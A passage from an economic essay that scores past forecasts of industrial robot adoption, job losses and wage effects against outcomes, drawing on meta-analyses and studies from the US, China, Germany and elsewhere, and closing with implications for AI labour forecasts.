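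Simple arithmetic could have ruled out the target at the time. Foxconn would have had to add 290,000 robots in the first year, when firms worldwide were buying fewer than 200,000 a year. A million robots in 2014 would have been about two-thirds of the world's stock. Foxconn's workforce was also too small for a million robots. CoRo Blog's *The truth about Foxconn’s Foxbot industrial robots* puts it at more than 1.2 million people. If each robot did the work of two people, a million would have replaced 2 million workers, far more than Foxconn had.

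Foxconn probably installed tens of thousands of robots. Demaitre (2016), in *How Well Did Our 2016 Robots and Markets Predictions Do?*, mentions reports that robots had replaced as many as 60,000 Foxconn workers. At one to two workers per robot, that would be 30,000 to 60,000 robots, or 3 to 6 percent of the target, two years after the deadline. This estimate is rough, since other machinery and weaker orders could explain some of the job losses, but only an enormous error would make the forecast correct.

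Ren Luo, a Taiwanese robotics professor, correctly predicted the shortfall, but his calculation was wrong. He argued in NTU-iCeiRA's *The Road to Million Army of Robots* that an industrial robot needs at least ten outstanding engineers to design, integrate and maintain it, so a million robots would need 10 million engineers. Engineers who have designed one installation can copy it hundreds of times, so the number of engineers needed does not rise in proportion to the number of robots. It depends more on how many different tasks a factory automates and how often those tasks change.

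Electronics assembly is difficult to automate because a factory has to handle small, delicate parts and rearrange its lines whenever a customer changes the design. A car plant, by contrast, can use the same welding robot for years. A person can learn new assembly steps quickly, while a robot may need new grippers, fixtures and programs. MIT Technology Review (2012) described Foxconn's workers as assembling devices by hand for Apple, Nintendo, Samsung and several other companies. Foxconn built some of its own robots, called Foxbots, so it had to develop and manufacture a new machine as well as find uses for it. General Motors had similar trouble in the 1980s, when it planned thousands of assembly robots before engineers had made them reliable.

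### Robots and workers in China

China fell short of these forecasts but still became by far the largest user of robots. TechRepublic reports that Oxford Economics estimated robots had eliminated 550,000 Chinese factory jobs since 2000, about twice its estimate for the United States. That is a small share of China's well over 100 million factory workers, and the estimate covers a period when China had far fewer robots than it has now.

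The economists Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang studied how robots affected Chinese workers, using a survey that interviews the same households repeatedly and a shift-share design like Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Greater exposure to robots reduced employment and hourly earnings, mainly among less educated workers. People who stayed employed worked longer hours, and some workers took technical training or retired early.

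These results resemble the American ones more than the Japanese or German ones. They are evidence that robots can harm workers even in a fast-growing manufacturing country, and that a forecast can correctly identify who loses even if it gets the number of robots wrong. However, the study compares local areas, so it does not show whether Oxford Economics' national estimate for China was too high or too low.

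### A forecast of jobs created by robots

In a 2011 study for the International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, the consultancy Metra Martech forecast that the spread of robots would create a million jobs worldwide over the next five years. It attributed close to three million existing jobs to the roughly one million robots already in use.

The assumption about adoption was sound, since the world added roughly 700,000 robots between 2011 and 2016. The job forecast is much harder to defend. A million new jobs would mean about 1.4 for each additional robot, more than twice the 0.64 that Hunt and Hunt had allowed for building and servicing robots. Metra Martech reached such totals by counting jobs in industries that use robots, arguing that some products would be too expensive or impossible to make without them. That argument is reasonable for some electronics, but car plants employed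 people before they had robots and would probably still employ many without them.

These jobs are as hard to count as displaced ones, and the sponsor had a commercial interest in a high figure. The million jobs are therefore unproven rather than wrong, by the same standard applied to the pessimistic forecasts. They are also not a net gain, because the forecast did not subtract jobs lost at competitors without robots.

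Oxford Economics' more modest claim, that new jobs would nearly match the losses, fits the evidence from Germany but not the evidence from the parts of the United States most exposed to robots.

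## Predicted and measured effects on wages

Forecasters wrote less about pay than about jobs, and rarely gave figures or dates. A 1982 study for the US Congress predicted that robots would raise real wages by raising productivity. Leontief compared workers with the horses that tractors had replaced. Hunt and Hunt expected a shift from semi-skilled to technical jobs. Economists have since pooled thousands of estimates of robots' effect on wages, and the average is close to zero, which gives little support to either the congressional study or Leontief. Hunt and Hunt's forecast has held up best, because it concerned which workers would gain or lose, not average pay.

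### What forecasters expected

*Robocalypse Now* (Autor and Salomons, 2017) quotes a 1983 passage in which Leontief compared workers with horses. He argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that the human role in production was therefore "bound to diminish". The passage does not mention wages, but the comparison implies that employers could end up offering less than a worker needs to live on. A farmer keeps a working horse only while its work is worth more than its feed and care, and tractors pushed the value of that work below the cost.

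The comparison is weaker than it looks because people, unlike horses, can learn another trade, own tractors and spend money on what tractors help to produce. Machines that displace people from one kind of work may therefore raise demand for them in another.

Hunt and Hunt called their expected change a "skill-twist" and considered it the real meaning of the robotics revolution. They did not forecast wages, but their reasoning suggests that engineers' pay should have risen more than technicians'. Engineers were already in short supply, while Hunt and Hunt expected most robot technicians to come from two-year courses at community colleges and worried that the colleges might train too many too quickly. They also expected carmakers to fill technical jobs by retraining their own skilled union members, which would leave few of the new jobs for the assemblers and labourers whose work the robots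 took over.

### Why robots can raise or lower pay

Average pay depends on how much each worker produces and on how much of that output goes to workers instead of to the owners of machines and buildings:

**Average pay = output per worker × labour's share of output**

Robots raise output per worker, but they also take over tasks that people were paid to do, which lowers labour's share of output. In a hypothetical economy where each worker produces $100,000 a year, robots reduce labour's share from 60 percent to 54 percent.

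| | Output per worker | Labour's share | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | $100,000 | 60% | $60,000 |
| Robots, small productivity gain | $105,000 | 54% | $56,700 |
| Robots, large productivity gain | $120,000 | 54% | $64,800 |

Pay falls if output per worker rises by less than about 11 percent and increases if it rises by more. A robot slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces is therefore worse for wages than a far cheaper one, even if both displace the same number of people.

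Average pay can also rise while many workers earn less. Suppose half the workers are machine operators who earned $50,000 before the robots were installed, and half are technicians who earned $70,000. After the large productivity gain, operators might earn $46,000 and technicians $83,600. Average pay would then be 8 percent higher even though operators' pay had fallen by 8 percent.

Economists disagree about whether new technology will raise or lower wages in the long run. In *Robot arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, it is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. It raises average wages if machines and other investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have. They reason that investors keep adding machines until the return on them falls back to its usual level, so the gain goes to workers. Wages in particular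 occupations may still fall.

Autor and Salomons describe other models in which workers lose. In some, skilled workers and owners of capital gain at first, but people who cannot afford to invest in machines or education end up poorer. In Daniel Susskind's model, machines take over one kind of work after another, no new kinds appear, and wages eventually collapse. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation makes labour cheaper, which gives firms more reason to create new tasks for people and can restore labour's share of income. Much of the disagreement is about whether new tasks appear quickly enough, which theory alone cannot settle.

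### Pooling the estimates

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024) pooled 2,586 estimates from 52 studies and found no clear evidence of a sizeable effect on wages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Robotics upon Labour Employment* (Tier, 2022) had found no clear effect on employment. *Will robot replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) examined both wages and employment. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2023) analysed wages in *Robots and Wages* and extended the analysis for the published version (2025).

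| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Studies | Estimates | Average effect | Publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Employment | 32 | 2,438 | No clear effect | None found |
| Guarascio and colleagues | Employment | 33 | 644 | Near zero | Little evidence |
| Guarascio and colleagues | Wages | 19 | 195 | Near zero | Towards negative results |
| Logchies and colleagues | Wages | 52 | 2,586 | Near zero | Inconsistent evidence |
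| *Robots and wages* | Wages | 55 | 2,468 | Near zero | Mainly in US studies |

The studies measure robots and pay in different units, so the researchers have to put them on a common scale. Tier and Guarascio and colleagues converted each estimate to a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely the outcome follows robot use once other influences are removed:

**Partial correlation = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom)**

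Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of observations. Partial correlations are easy to misread. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for American employment, a fall of 0.39 percentage points with a standard error of 0.09, gives a t of about −4.3 and, with 722 commuting zones, a partial correlation of about −0.16. Tier uses a rule of thumb in which 0.07 is a small effect, 0.17 a medium one and 0.33 a large one, so a result that implies six lost jobs per robot counts as small. Guarascio and colleagues set the threshold for a small effect at 0.3, which this result does not reach.

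A low partial correlation therefore does not prove that robots did little harm, but the pooled averages are far below either threshold. Before any correction, Guarascio and colleagues' average partial correlation was −0.02 for employment and −0.03 for wages.

### Correcting for publication bias

Those averages could be misleading if researchers and journals prefer striking results. A small or imprecise study has to find a large effect for the result to be statistically significant. If researchers tend to publish significant wage losses and leave out other results, imprecise studies will report bigger losses than precise ones. Guarascio and colleagues tested for this pattern by fitting a line:

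**Reported correlation = corrected average + bias × standard error**

The corrected average is the line's value for a perfectly precise study. For employment, six versions of this calculation gave averages between −0.006 and 0.024, none distinguishable from zero, and showed no clear sign of bias. For wages, several versions showed a strong bias towards negative results, and the corrected average ranged from −0.03 to 0.09. Relying on the most precise wage estimates instead gave an average of about −0.005. The sign of the wage effect therefore depends on the correction method, but no method produced a large effect.

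*Robots and wages* reports little publication bias overall, but finds evidence that researchers studying the United States preferentially selected negative results. This is a reason to discount the average estimate from American studies, which supply most of the evidence of harm, though it does not show that any particular study is wrong.

### Why the estimates differ

Differences between countries are clearest for employment. In Guarascio and colleagues' main comparison, American estimates are about 0.10 lower than those from emerging economies, a small but not negligible difference on Tier's scale, while estimates from the European Union are only about 0.01 lower. The published version, *Robots vs. Workers* (2025), reports minimal overall effects but worse results in the United States, in manufacturing and for middle-skilled workers.

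Studies also reported better employment results when they did not correct for the tendency of growing firms and industries to buy robots. Estimated effects over longer periods were often worse than short-run effects, though not in every version. If this pattern is real, it contradicts the common expectation that later growth makes up for early job losses.

Guarascio and colleagues found that studies of whole countries reported better wage results than studies of firms or industries, but Jurkat and colleagues found that country-level estimates were more negative. Both teams found worse wage results in manufacturing. In their 2023 version, Jurkat and colleagues also found slight evidence that skilled workers did better than others, but the 2025 version reports no economically significant wage effect for any group of countries or workers. The explanations for the differences between studies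 are therefore much less certain than the near-zero average.

That average is also less reliable than it would be if the meta-analyses didn't draw on overlapping research. In Tier's collection, 84.5 percent of the estimates used robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, and few studies covered developing countries. The federation counts a robot from 1993 the same as one from 2021. Its figures can also differ greatly from trade records. In Malaysia, recorded net imports of robots were about 50 times the federation's figure for installations. Pooling more studies that use these counts will not correct any errors in them.

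### What an average near zero can hide

An average wage effect near zero can mean that robots hardly affect anyone's pay or that gains and losses cancel out, and the single-country studies suggest a good deal of cancelling. Wages fell in the American areas most exposed to robots, rose in the most exposed Japanese areas and hardly changed on average in Germany, where machine operators lost and managers gained. In Norway, Erling Barth and co-authors found that robots widened the pay gap between high- and low-skilled workers. Researchers found that robots widened the pay gap between men and women in a group of 20 European countries but narrowed it in the United States.

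The estimates also measure different things. Some cover hourly wages and others yearly earnings, which fall when people work less even if their hourly pay doesn't change. Dutch workers at automating firms lost earnings mostly because they worked less, so a study of hourly wages would have missed most of the loss. Other studies follow only people who keep their jobs. Jurkat and colleagues found that estimates were more positive when researchers looked at workers who stayed in the same sector, as one would expect if those who lost most had left. The thesis behind the New Zealand study, Logchies (2024), *Do robots decrease humans' wages?*, also found that the definition of wages affected the results.

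Comparisons between places or industries don't measure gains and losses that all of them share. An average of such estimates is good evidence that robots did not cause large wage losses in most of the places that adopted them, but weaker evidence about whether a country's workers as a whole became richer or poorer.

### Automation and American wage inequality

Acemoglu and Restrepo found a much larger effect when they studied differences in pay between groups instead of average pay. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), they divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over. The estimate was high for a group if many of its members had done routine jobs in industries where labour's share of income later fell.

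Wages grew least in the groups with the highest scores, many of them men without a college degree. These differences accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. The average effect on wages can still be near zero, because a fall in operators' pay and a rise in engineers' pay can cancel out while greatly increasing inequality.

The estimate combines the effects of robots, specialised software and other automated machinery, and robots were a small part of business investment throughout the period. Labour's share can also fall for reasons other than automation. Autor and Salomons cite research, some of it Autor's own, that attributes the decline mainly to the growth of a few dominant firms in each industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that their result holds after allowing for firms' market power and the decline of unions. That makes automation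 a convincing cause of rising inequality, but the exact percentage depends on how well the fall in labour's share identifies automation.

In *Robots and wage polarisation*, Adachi (2024) finds the same pattern for robots specifically. They replace American workers most readily in production and material-moving jobs, the occupations that forecasters had singled out in the early 1980s. Adachi also links the spread of robots to slower wage growth in these occupations.

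### How the wage forecasts compare with the record

The congressional study was right that robots could raise productivity, but the gain seems to have been modest. In *Do robots boost productivity?*, Schneider (2025) pooled more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots had so far boosted productivity only slightly at best. Schneider also found strong publication bias in favour of positive results. The best support for the forecast comes from Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who found that robots raised both productivity and hourly wages across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. But for the United States, the country the congressional study was about, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that robots lowered wages nationally. The forecast was therefore probably wrong about the direction of the wage effect in the United States, and it remains unproven elsewhere.

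Leontief's comparison of workers to horses has so far not held for workers in general. Autor and Salomons studied 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007 and found that industries cut jobs as their productivity rose, but that employment elsewhere grew by more than those losses, an alternative that displaced horses did not have. The comparison fits less-educated workers better, since their real earnings had fallen sharply over two or three decades in the United States, Britain and Germany. Economists usually attribute that fall to a broad shift in demand towards skilled labour, of which robots were only a part. Leontief gave no date, so the comparison could still prove right.

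Acemoglu and Restrepo's projection for 2025 was one of the few wage forecasts with both a figure and a date, but American firms bought too few robots to test it.

Danish firms that bought robots spent less on pay for production workers and more on pay for engineers and skilled technicians, as Hunt and Hunt's "skill twist" implied. German factories also moved many of their existing workers into new jobs, much as Hunt and Hunt had expected American carmakers to do. Hunt and Hunt were less accurate about which workers would lose. They expected losses among semi-skilled and unskilled workers, but Guarascio and colleagues found the clearest wage losses among medium-skilled workers and no consistent result for the low-skilled.

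Ayres and Miller's warning that displaced workers might have to take worse-paid service jobs was also partly right. Autor and Salomons found that rising productivity in manufacturing moved employment into services, including cleaning and food service as well as health, education and finance. The growth in services favoured highly skilled workers much more than low-skilled ones, so displaced welders' prospects depended heavily on whether they could retrain for the better jobs.

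## The errors that recur across the forecasts

The most common error was to expect too many robots. Of the ten forecasts of robot numbers in the first table, seven were too high, and six of those were at least twice the actual number.

| Forecast | Robots in | Year | Predicted | Outcome | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelberger (1980) | United States | 1990 | 150,000 | 37,000 | 4.1 | Too high |
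| Robot Institute of America (1981) | United States | 1990 | 75,000–100,000 | 37,000 | 2.0–2.7 | Too high |
| Hunt and Hunt (1983) | United States | 1990 | 50,000–100,000 | 37,000 | 1.4–2.7 | Too high |
| Tani's time lag (1987) | West Germany | 1990 | 57,000 | about 23,000 | 2.5 | Too high |
| Tani's main model (1987) | Japan (advanced types) | 1995 | 365,000 | 234,000–390,000 | 0.9–1.6 | About right |
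| S-shaped curve reported by Tani (1987) | Japan (advanced types) | 1995 | under 142,000 | 234,000–390,000 | under 0.6 | Too low |
| Foxconn's chairman (2011) | Foxconn | 2014 | 1 million | 30,000–60,000 (2016) | 17–33 | Too high |
| Boston Consulting Group (2015) | World | 2025 | 4–5.6 million | 5 million | 0.8–1.1 | About right |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo's aggressive scenario (2017) | United States | 2025 | 840,000 | 393,700 (2024) | 2.1 | Too high |
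| Oxford Economics (2019) | World | 2030 | up to 20 million | 7.7 million (projected) | 2.6 | Too high |

The German outcome is an estimate based on the average growth rate from 1985 to 1994. Forecasts about jobs are harder to score, and four of the nine below have no measurable outcome.

| Forecast | Quantity | Year | Predicted | Outcome | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choate (c. 1982) | US factory workers displaced by robots and foreign production | late 1980s | 10–15 million | 74,000–111,000 by robots | over 90 | Too high for robots alone |
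| Cetron and O'Toole (1982) | US robot technicians | 1990 | 1.5 million | under 24,000 | over 60 | Too high |
| Hunt and Hunt (1983) | US jobs displaced, gross | 1990 | 100,000–200,000 | 74,000–111,000 | 0.9–2.7 | Probably too high |
| Ayres and Miller (1981) | US operative jobs replaced | 2025 | almost all of 8 million | under 1 million | over 8 | Too high, if read as a forecast |
| Leontief and Duchin (1984) | US labour saved by automation of all kinds | 2000 | 20 million workers | not observable | – | Cannot be scored |
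| Saito and Nakamura (1989) | Japanese jobs lost, net | 1990 | 23,000 | not observable | – | Cannot be scored |
| Metra Martech (2011) | Jobs created worldwide | 2016 | 1 million | not observable | – | Cannot be scored |
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | US jobs at high risk | c. 2023–33 | 47% | technical potential only | – | Cannot be scored |
| Oxford Economics (2019) | Factory jobs lost worldwide, before new jobs | 2030 | up to 20 million | 6.1 million (projected) | 3.3 | Too high |

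All the job outcomes are estimates, made by multiplying a number of robots by an assumed number of jobs displaced per robot. They are precise enough to show that a forecast was off by a factor of ten, but not that it was off by a third.

### Mistaking technical potential for a forecast

Ayres and Miller asked what robots could do, and Frey and Osborne rated what computer-controlled equipment could do. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that ratings of this kind are "not informative about the equilibrium impact of automation", because they ignore how other industries and occupations respond. The economist Bela Gold, whom Hunt and Hunt cite, studied technological change in many industries and found that even major innovations had fallen far short of expectations, because analysts concentrated on the new machine and neglected the rest of the production process.

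Readers were often more to blame for the errors than forecasters. Ayres and Miller wrote that replacing even 3 million workers would take at least twenty years, but popular writers dropped such qualifications. *The Omni Future Almanac* (1982), quoted in Gizmodo's *17 Jobs That Robots Were Supposed to Have Stolen By Now*, predicted the "rapid elimination of most manual factory jobs" by 2000. American manufacturing employment fell by less than a tenth between 1980 and 2000.

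This confusion explains only a few of the errors, though. Engelberger, Foxconn's chairman and Oxford Economics all predicted how many robots firms would install, and their predictions were also too high.

### Expecting adoption too soon

Forecasters often assumed that robots would keep spreading as fast as they had at first, but growth slowed as the stock became larger. The number of robots in the United States grew by 47 percent a year from 1982 to 1985. It grew by about 10 percent a year from 1991, when the count was 37,000, to 2005, when Assembly reported 158,000. Control Design (2020) gives 293,000 robots for 2019, and growth from then to 2024 averaged 6 percent a year. These figures come from two organisations, but that can't explain such a large slowdown.

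The Michigan Delphi panel also expected robots to spread quickly to new industries. It predicted that car makers would take only 22.5 percent of robot shipments in 1985, according to figures that Hunt and Hunt reproduce. In the mid-1980s, the car industry and related firms still had nearly half of American robots.

Some forecasts were too low. The S-shaped curve for Japan fell far short, and the Boston Consulting Group's main scenario was about a fifth below the actual world stock. The consultants assumed growth of 10 percent a year for a technology that had been on sale for half a century. The worst overestimates came from people who extended a short boom or took one company's plans at face value, which is a narrower error than generally expecting too much of technology.

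### Holding output fixed

A forecaster who assumes output will stay the same counts every task a robot takes over as a lost job. Leontief made a version of this assumption in 1982, when he suggested that people might have to share the remaining work by working shorter hours. He noted that the working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to less than 42 by the mid-1940s, and had fallen more slowly since. Conversable Economist points out that this argument tacitly assumes production will soon satisfy everyone's wants, so further productivity gains can only reduce the work available.

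Hunt and Hunt also held output fixed when they calculated the share of welders and painters that robots would displace, because they divided the displaced jobs by 1980 employment. They called the assumption highly unrealistic but preferred a known figure to a projection of unknown accuracy. Their caution was reasonable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected American employment to grow by 6.5 percent between 2014 and 2024, but its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports growth of 12.9 percent. The difference is millions of jobs, far more than the 600,000 that may have been lost to the robots added over roughly the same decade.

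Robots can reduce employment even when output grows. Output rose in the American industries that bought the most robots, yet employment fell in the places that depended on those industries. In France, the firms that adopted robots grew, but their industries appear to have lost jobs. Assuming fixed output is therefore a poor way to forecast employment across a whole economy over twenty years, but it is a less serious error for a single industry whose growing firms take most of their new customers from competitors.

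### Missing who would lose, and where

A forecast can get the national total roughly right and still be of little use to the places that lose jobs if it doesn't identify them. The early American forecasters mostly avoided this error. Hunt and Hunt expected Michigan to have between 6,761 and 11,951 robots in 1990, or 12 to 14 percent of their national forecast, although the state had only 5.8 percent of the country's manufacturing production workers. They assigned robots to the state according to its share of car industry workers and of other manufacturing workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo later found that seven of the ten most exposed commuting zones were in Michigan. Ayres and Miller also identified the right region, and both teams correctly singled out welders and assemblers.

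These forecasters missed the job losses outside the factory. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the strongest effects in manufacturing, but employment also fell in construction, retail and personal services. The early forecasters also did not estimate job losses at competitors that had no robots.

Frey and Osborne were right about production work as a whole but not about which factory occupations would shrink.

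### Mistaking a recession for automation

Fears about robots were strongest when unemployment was high. Employment in the American car industry fell from 1,004,900 in 1978 to 717,000 in May 1982, a loss of almost 288,000 jobs. Hunt and Hunt estimated that the United States had at most 7,000 robots at the end of 1982. At two jobs per robot, they could have displaced no more than 14,000 people, or 5 percent of the car industry's loss, even if every robot had been in a car plant. The recession and imports caused most of the decline. Similarly, Walter Buckingham partly blamed automation for unemployment in Detroit that the 1961 recession had caused.

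The opposite mistake is easy to make during a recovery, when employment can rise even if robots are displacing workers. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents robot makers, pointed out that American industry installed about 135,000 robots between 2010 and 2015, while the car industry added 230,000 employees. It presented the two figures as good news about automation, but car sales were recovering from a deep slump, and the plants might have hired even more people without the robots.

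Recessions don't explain all the pessimistic forecasts. In 2019, when American unemployment was very low, Oxford Economics published its estimate of 20 million lost jobs. Recessions probably affect the attention a forecast gets more than the calculations behind it.

### Overestimating jobs in making and servicing robots

The forecasts of 1.5 million technicians and 800,000 robot makers were off by larger factors than almost any forecast of the number of robots. The forecasters treated robots as a new mass industry, like cars, and never compared the number of workers with the number of machines.

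Employment at robot makers is an incomplete test of these forecasts. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research showing that about two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it. The Commerce Department's count of 1,345 employees at American robot companies in 1989 leaves out those jobs. Cetron and O'Toole's forecast would be right only if there were about a thousand times as many of those jobs as employees in the department's count.

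### Separating the two parts of an error

A forecast of displaced jobs multiplies a number of robots by a number of jobs per robot, so its overall error is the product of two smaller ones:

**Forecast ÷ outcome = (robots forecast ÷ actual robots) × (jobs per robot forecast ÷ actual jobs per robot)**

Hunt and Hunt assumed two jobs per robot, while Acemoglu and Restrepo's later national estimate is 3.3. Taking 75,000 robots, the middle of Hunt and Hunt's range, the calculation is:

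**(75,000 ÷ 37,000) × (2 ÷ 3.3) ≈ 2.0 × 0.6 ≈ 1.2**

On this reading, Hunt and Hunt expected twice as many robots as there turned out to be but underestimated how many jobs each would displace by about 40 percent, so their total of 150,000 jobs was only about a fifth too high. This calculation uses the middle of their range only for simplicity, and Hunt and Hunt warned against treating it as the most likely value.

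The comparison is misleading, because the two figures measure different things. Hunt and Hunt's two jobs are gross and count only the work that a robot takes over. The figure of 3.3 is the net change in employment across the whole country, including shops that lost customers and firms that gained from cheaper goods. A net loss can exceed the gross displacement when displaced workers spend less, so the accounting needs an extra term:

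**Net job loss = gross displacement + jobs lost through lower spending − jobs created**

Hunt and Hunt did not estimate the middle term, but they did subtract the jobs they expected robots to create, about 0.64 per robot, which leaves a net loss of 1.36 jobs per robot. The table compares gross figures with gross and net with net. Figures for gross job losses per robot range from two, the United Nations' rule of thumb, to three, which Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their model.

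| | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 75,000 | 37,000 | 2.0 |
| Jobs per robot (gross) | 2 | 2–3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Gross displacement | 150,000 | 74,000–111,000 | 1.4–2.0 |
| Jobs per robot (net) | 1.36 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Net job loss | 102,000 | 122,000 | 0.8 |

The gross forecast was too high, almost entirely because it overestimated the number of robots. The net forecast may have been slightly too low, because it also underestimated the effect of each robot, which more than offset the overestimate of their number. The evidence for the first conclusion is much stronger, because nobody has measured the net effect of 1980s robots. The figure of 3.3 comes from robots that firms added between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the most exposed zones had not been falling behind before 1990, although many of them made cars and probably already had robots. This is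 a mild reason to doubt that the earlier robots eliminated as many jobs each.

### What the more accurate forecasters did

Hunt and Hunt gave a fixed date and a range, compared robots with earlier technologies, and estimated the number of robots before estimating job losses. Starting with the number of robots helped most, because even the industry's highest forecast, 150,000 robots, could not have led to an estimate of 10 million lost jobs. A forecast with a date and a range can be checked, but it can still be wrong. Engelberger gave a date and was off by a factor of four, and the actual number of robots was below Hunt and Hunt's whole range.

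Comparable technologies were a useful check, but the best comparison depended on the period. The growth rate of computers, 25 percent a year, was close to that of American robots from 1982 to 1990 but far too high over a longer period. The U.S. International Trade Commission put the 1982 stock of robots outside the Communist countries at about 50,000. At 25 percent a year, that would have grown to more than 700 million by 2025. At 12 percent, the rate for numerically controlled machine tools in the 1970s, it would have grown to 6.5 million, fairly close to the actual 5 million.

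The two forecasts that were about right both compared the cost of a robot with the cost of a worker. Tani's main model also did well for 1990, the earlier of its dates. It gave 154,000 advanced robots for Japan, and the American trade association's count, published in the Los Angeles Times the next year, was 176,000. But Tani's results varied enormously with the assumed growth in wages, and the Boston Consulting Group expected far more robots in the United States than arrived. Comparing costs is a sensible method, but two successes don't prove it reliable.

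Pessimistic scenarios often came closest. Tanner and Adolfson's study for the Department of Transportation forecast 18,500 to 35,700 robots in the North American car industry in 1990, according to Hunt and Hunt. The lowest figure assumed weak car sales and strong foreign competition. If American car makers still had about half of the country's robots, they had roughly 18,000, close to that figure.

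### How accurate are other technology and employment forecasts?

Researchers have rarely checked long-range technology forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews the few studies that exist. In one, Fye and co-authors counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the predicted waiting time. An event forecast for ten years ahead could therefore happen up to three years early or late and still count. About 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of those that looked further ahead did.

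Engelberger's forecast of 150,000 robots fails this rule by a wide margin, because the robot count reached that number about fifteen years late. Hunt and Hunt's lowest figure also fails, because the count reached it about four years late on a seven-year forecast. The Boston Consulting Group's forecast of 4 million passes, since the world reached that number in about 2023.

Albright examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Robots combine computing with machinery that has to fit into a particular factory, so the accuracy of forecasts about them may be closer to that in the other fields.

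Kott and Perconti found high accuracy in 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge whether each technology existed, and a tested prototype in any developed country counted. This standard measures invention rather than adoption, so under it a forecaster who predicted in 1981 that robots would one day have touch and vision would count as right even if hardly any factories had bought such robots.

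Official employment projections have a longer record. Veneri (1997) found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had correctly projected whether employment would rise or fall in all nine major occupational groups by 1995, though it underestimated employment in six of them. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) reports that the agency had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time.

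The Bureau of Labor Statistics correctly projected the direction of employment change 77 percent of the time for 2012–22, and it reports 86 percent for 2014–24. The second figure is only slightly better than the 82 percent that someone would have scored by predicting growth in every major group, since employment grew in 18 of the 22.

The agency also compares its projections with the simple assumption that every occupation will keep its current share of employment. For the major groups, the agency's errors totaled 9.6 percentage points, against 11.5 for the assumption. For individual occupations the gap was narrower, 19.6 against 21.1. The agency did much better on production jobs, where its error was 0.29 points and the assumption's was 0.84. Forecasters could evidently predict the long decline in factory work's share of employment, even though they could not say how much of it robots would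 cause.

Official forecasters have also underestimated job losses from technology, so forecasts do not always exaggerate them. They projected that the United States would add 385,000 secretaries (outside law and medicine) between 1988 and 2000, but the number fell by 59,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Evaluating 1988–2000 employment projections* (2004) explains that better office equipment made secretaries more productive and led managers to do more of their own routine work.

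### Limits of the comparison

The forecasts in the tables are not all independent of one another. Hunt and Hunt drew on the trade association, the Delphi panel and General Motors, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's projection used the Boston Consulting Group's figures. The three American forecasts for 1990 in the first table are also judged against the same outcome, so an unexpected slump in the car industry made all of them look worse.

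Striking forecasts are also easier to find. Hunt and Hunt collected the most extreme claims in order to refute them, and Gizmodo revived the almanac's predictions decades later because they had proved wrong. Few people reprint a modest forecast, such as Saito and Nakamura's loss of 23,000 Japanese jobs. The tables therefore probably exaggerate how wrong forecasters were on average. This bias is less of a concern for the American robot forecasts for 1990, which Hunt and Hunt chose as the most respected in the industry.

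The outcomes are uncertain too. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) noted that even the trade association's staff questioned some of its robot figures. Estimates of job losses are much less certain than robot counts. If each robot eliminated six jobs, the largest local estimate, the 37,000 robots in the United States in 1990 would have eliminated 222,000 jobs. That is far below Choate's 10 million, but it would make Hunt and Hunt's forecast too low instead of too high.

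## Whether the record should change forecasts of AI and jobs

Most of the robot forecasts that failed were wrong because firms installed fewer robots than forecasters expected. This is a good reason to discount any projection that assumes employers will soon use AI for whatever it can do, but it gives little reason to discount projections that already assume slow adoption. The robot record is also not a guide to how fast AI itself will improve, and forecasters have recently underestimated that pace.

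### Five projections

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the main study of American robots, published one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity. He calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or roughly 0.7 percent over a decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises his main reason, which is that most of the tasks AI could affect were low in value or beyond what it could do reliably. The estimate does not cover jobs, and AI that adds little to productivity could still displace many workers.

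AI has improved much since then. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a test in which expert judges compared the work of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, with experienced professionals' work on 220 tasks. They rated the model's work at least as good 83 percent of the time. Acemoglu's view of what AI could do reliably has therefore quickly become outdated, but his productivity estimate has not yet been proved wrong. Economists still dispute whether AI has affected the productivity statistics at all.

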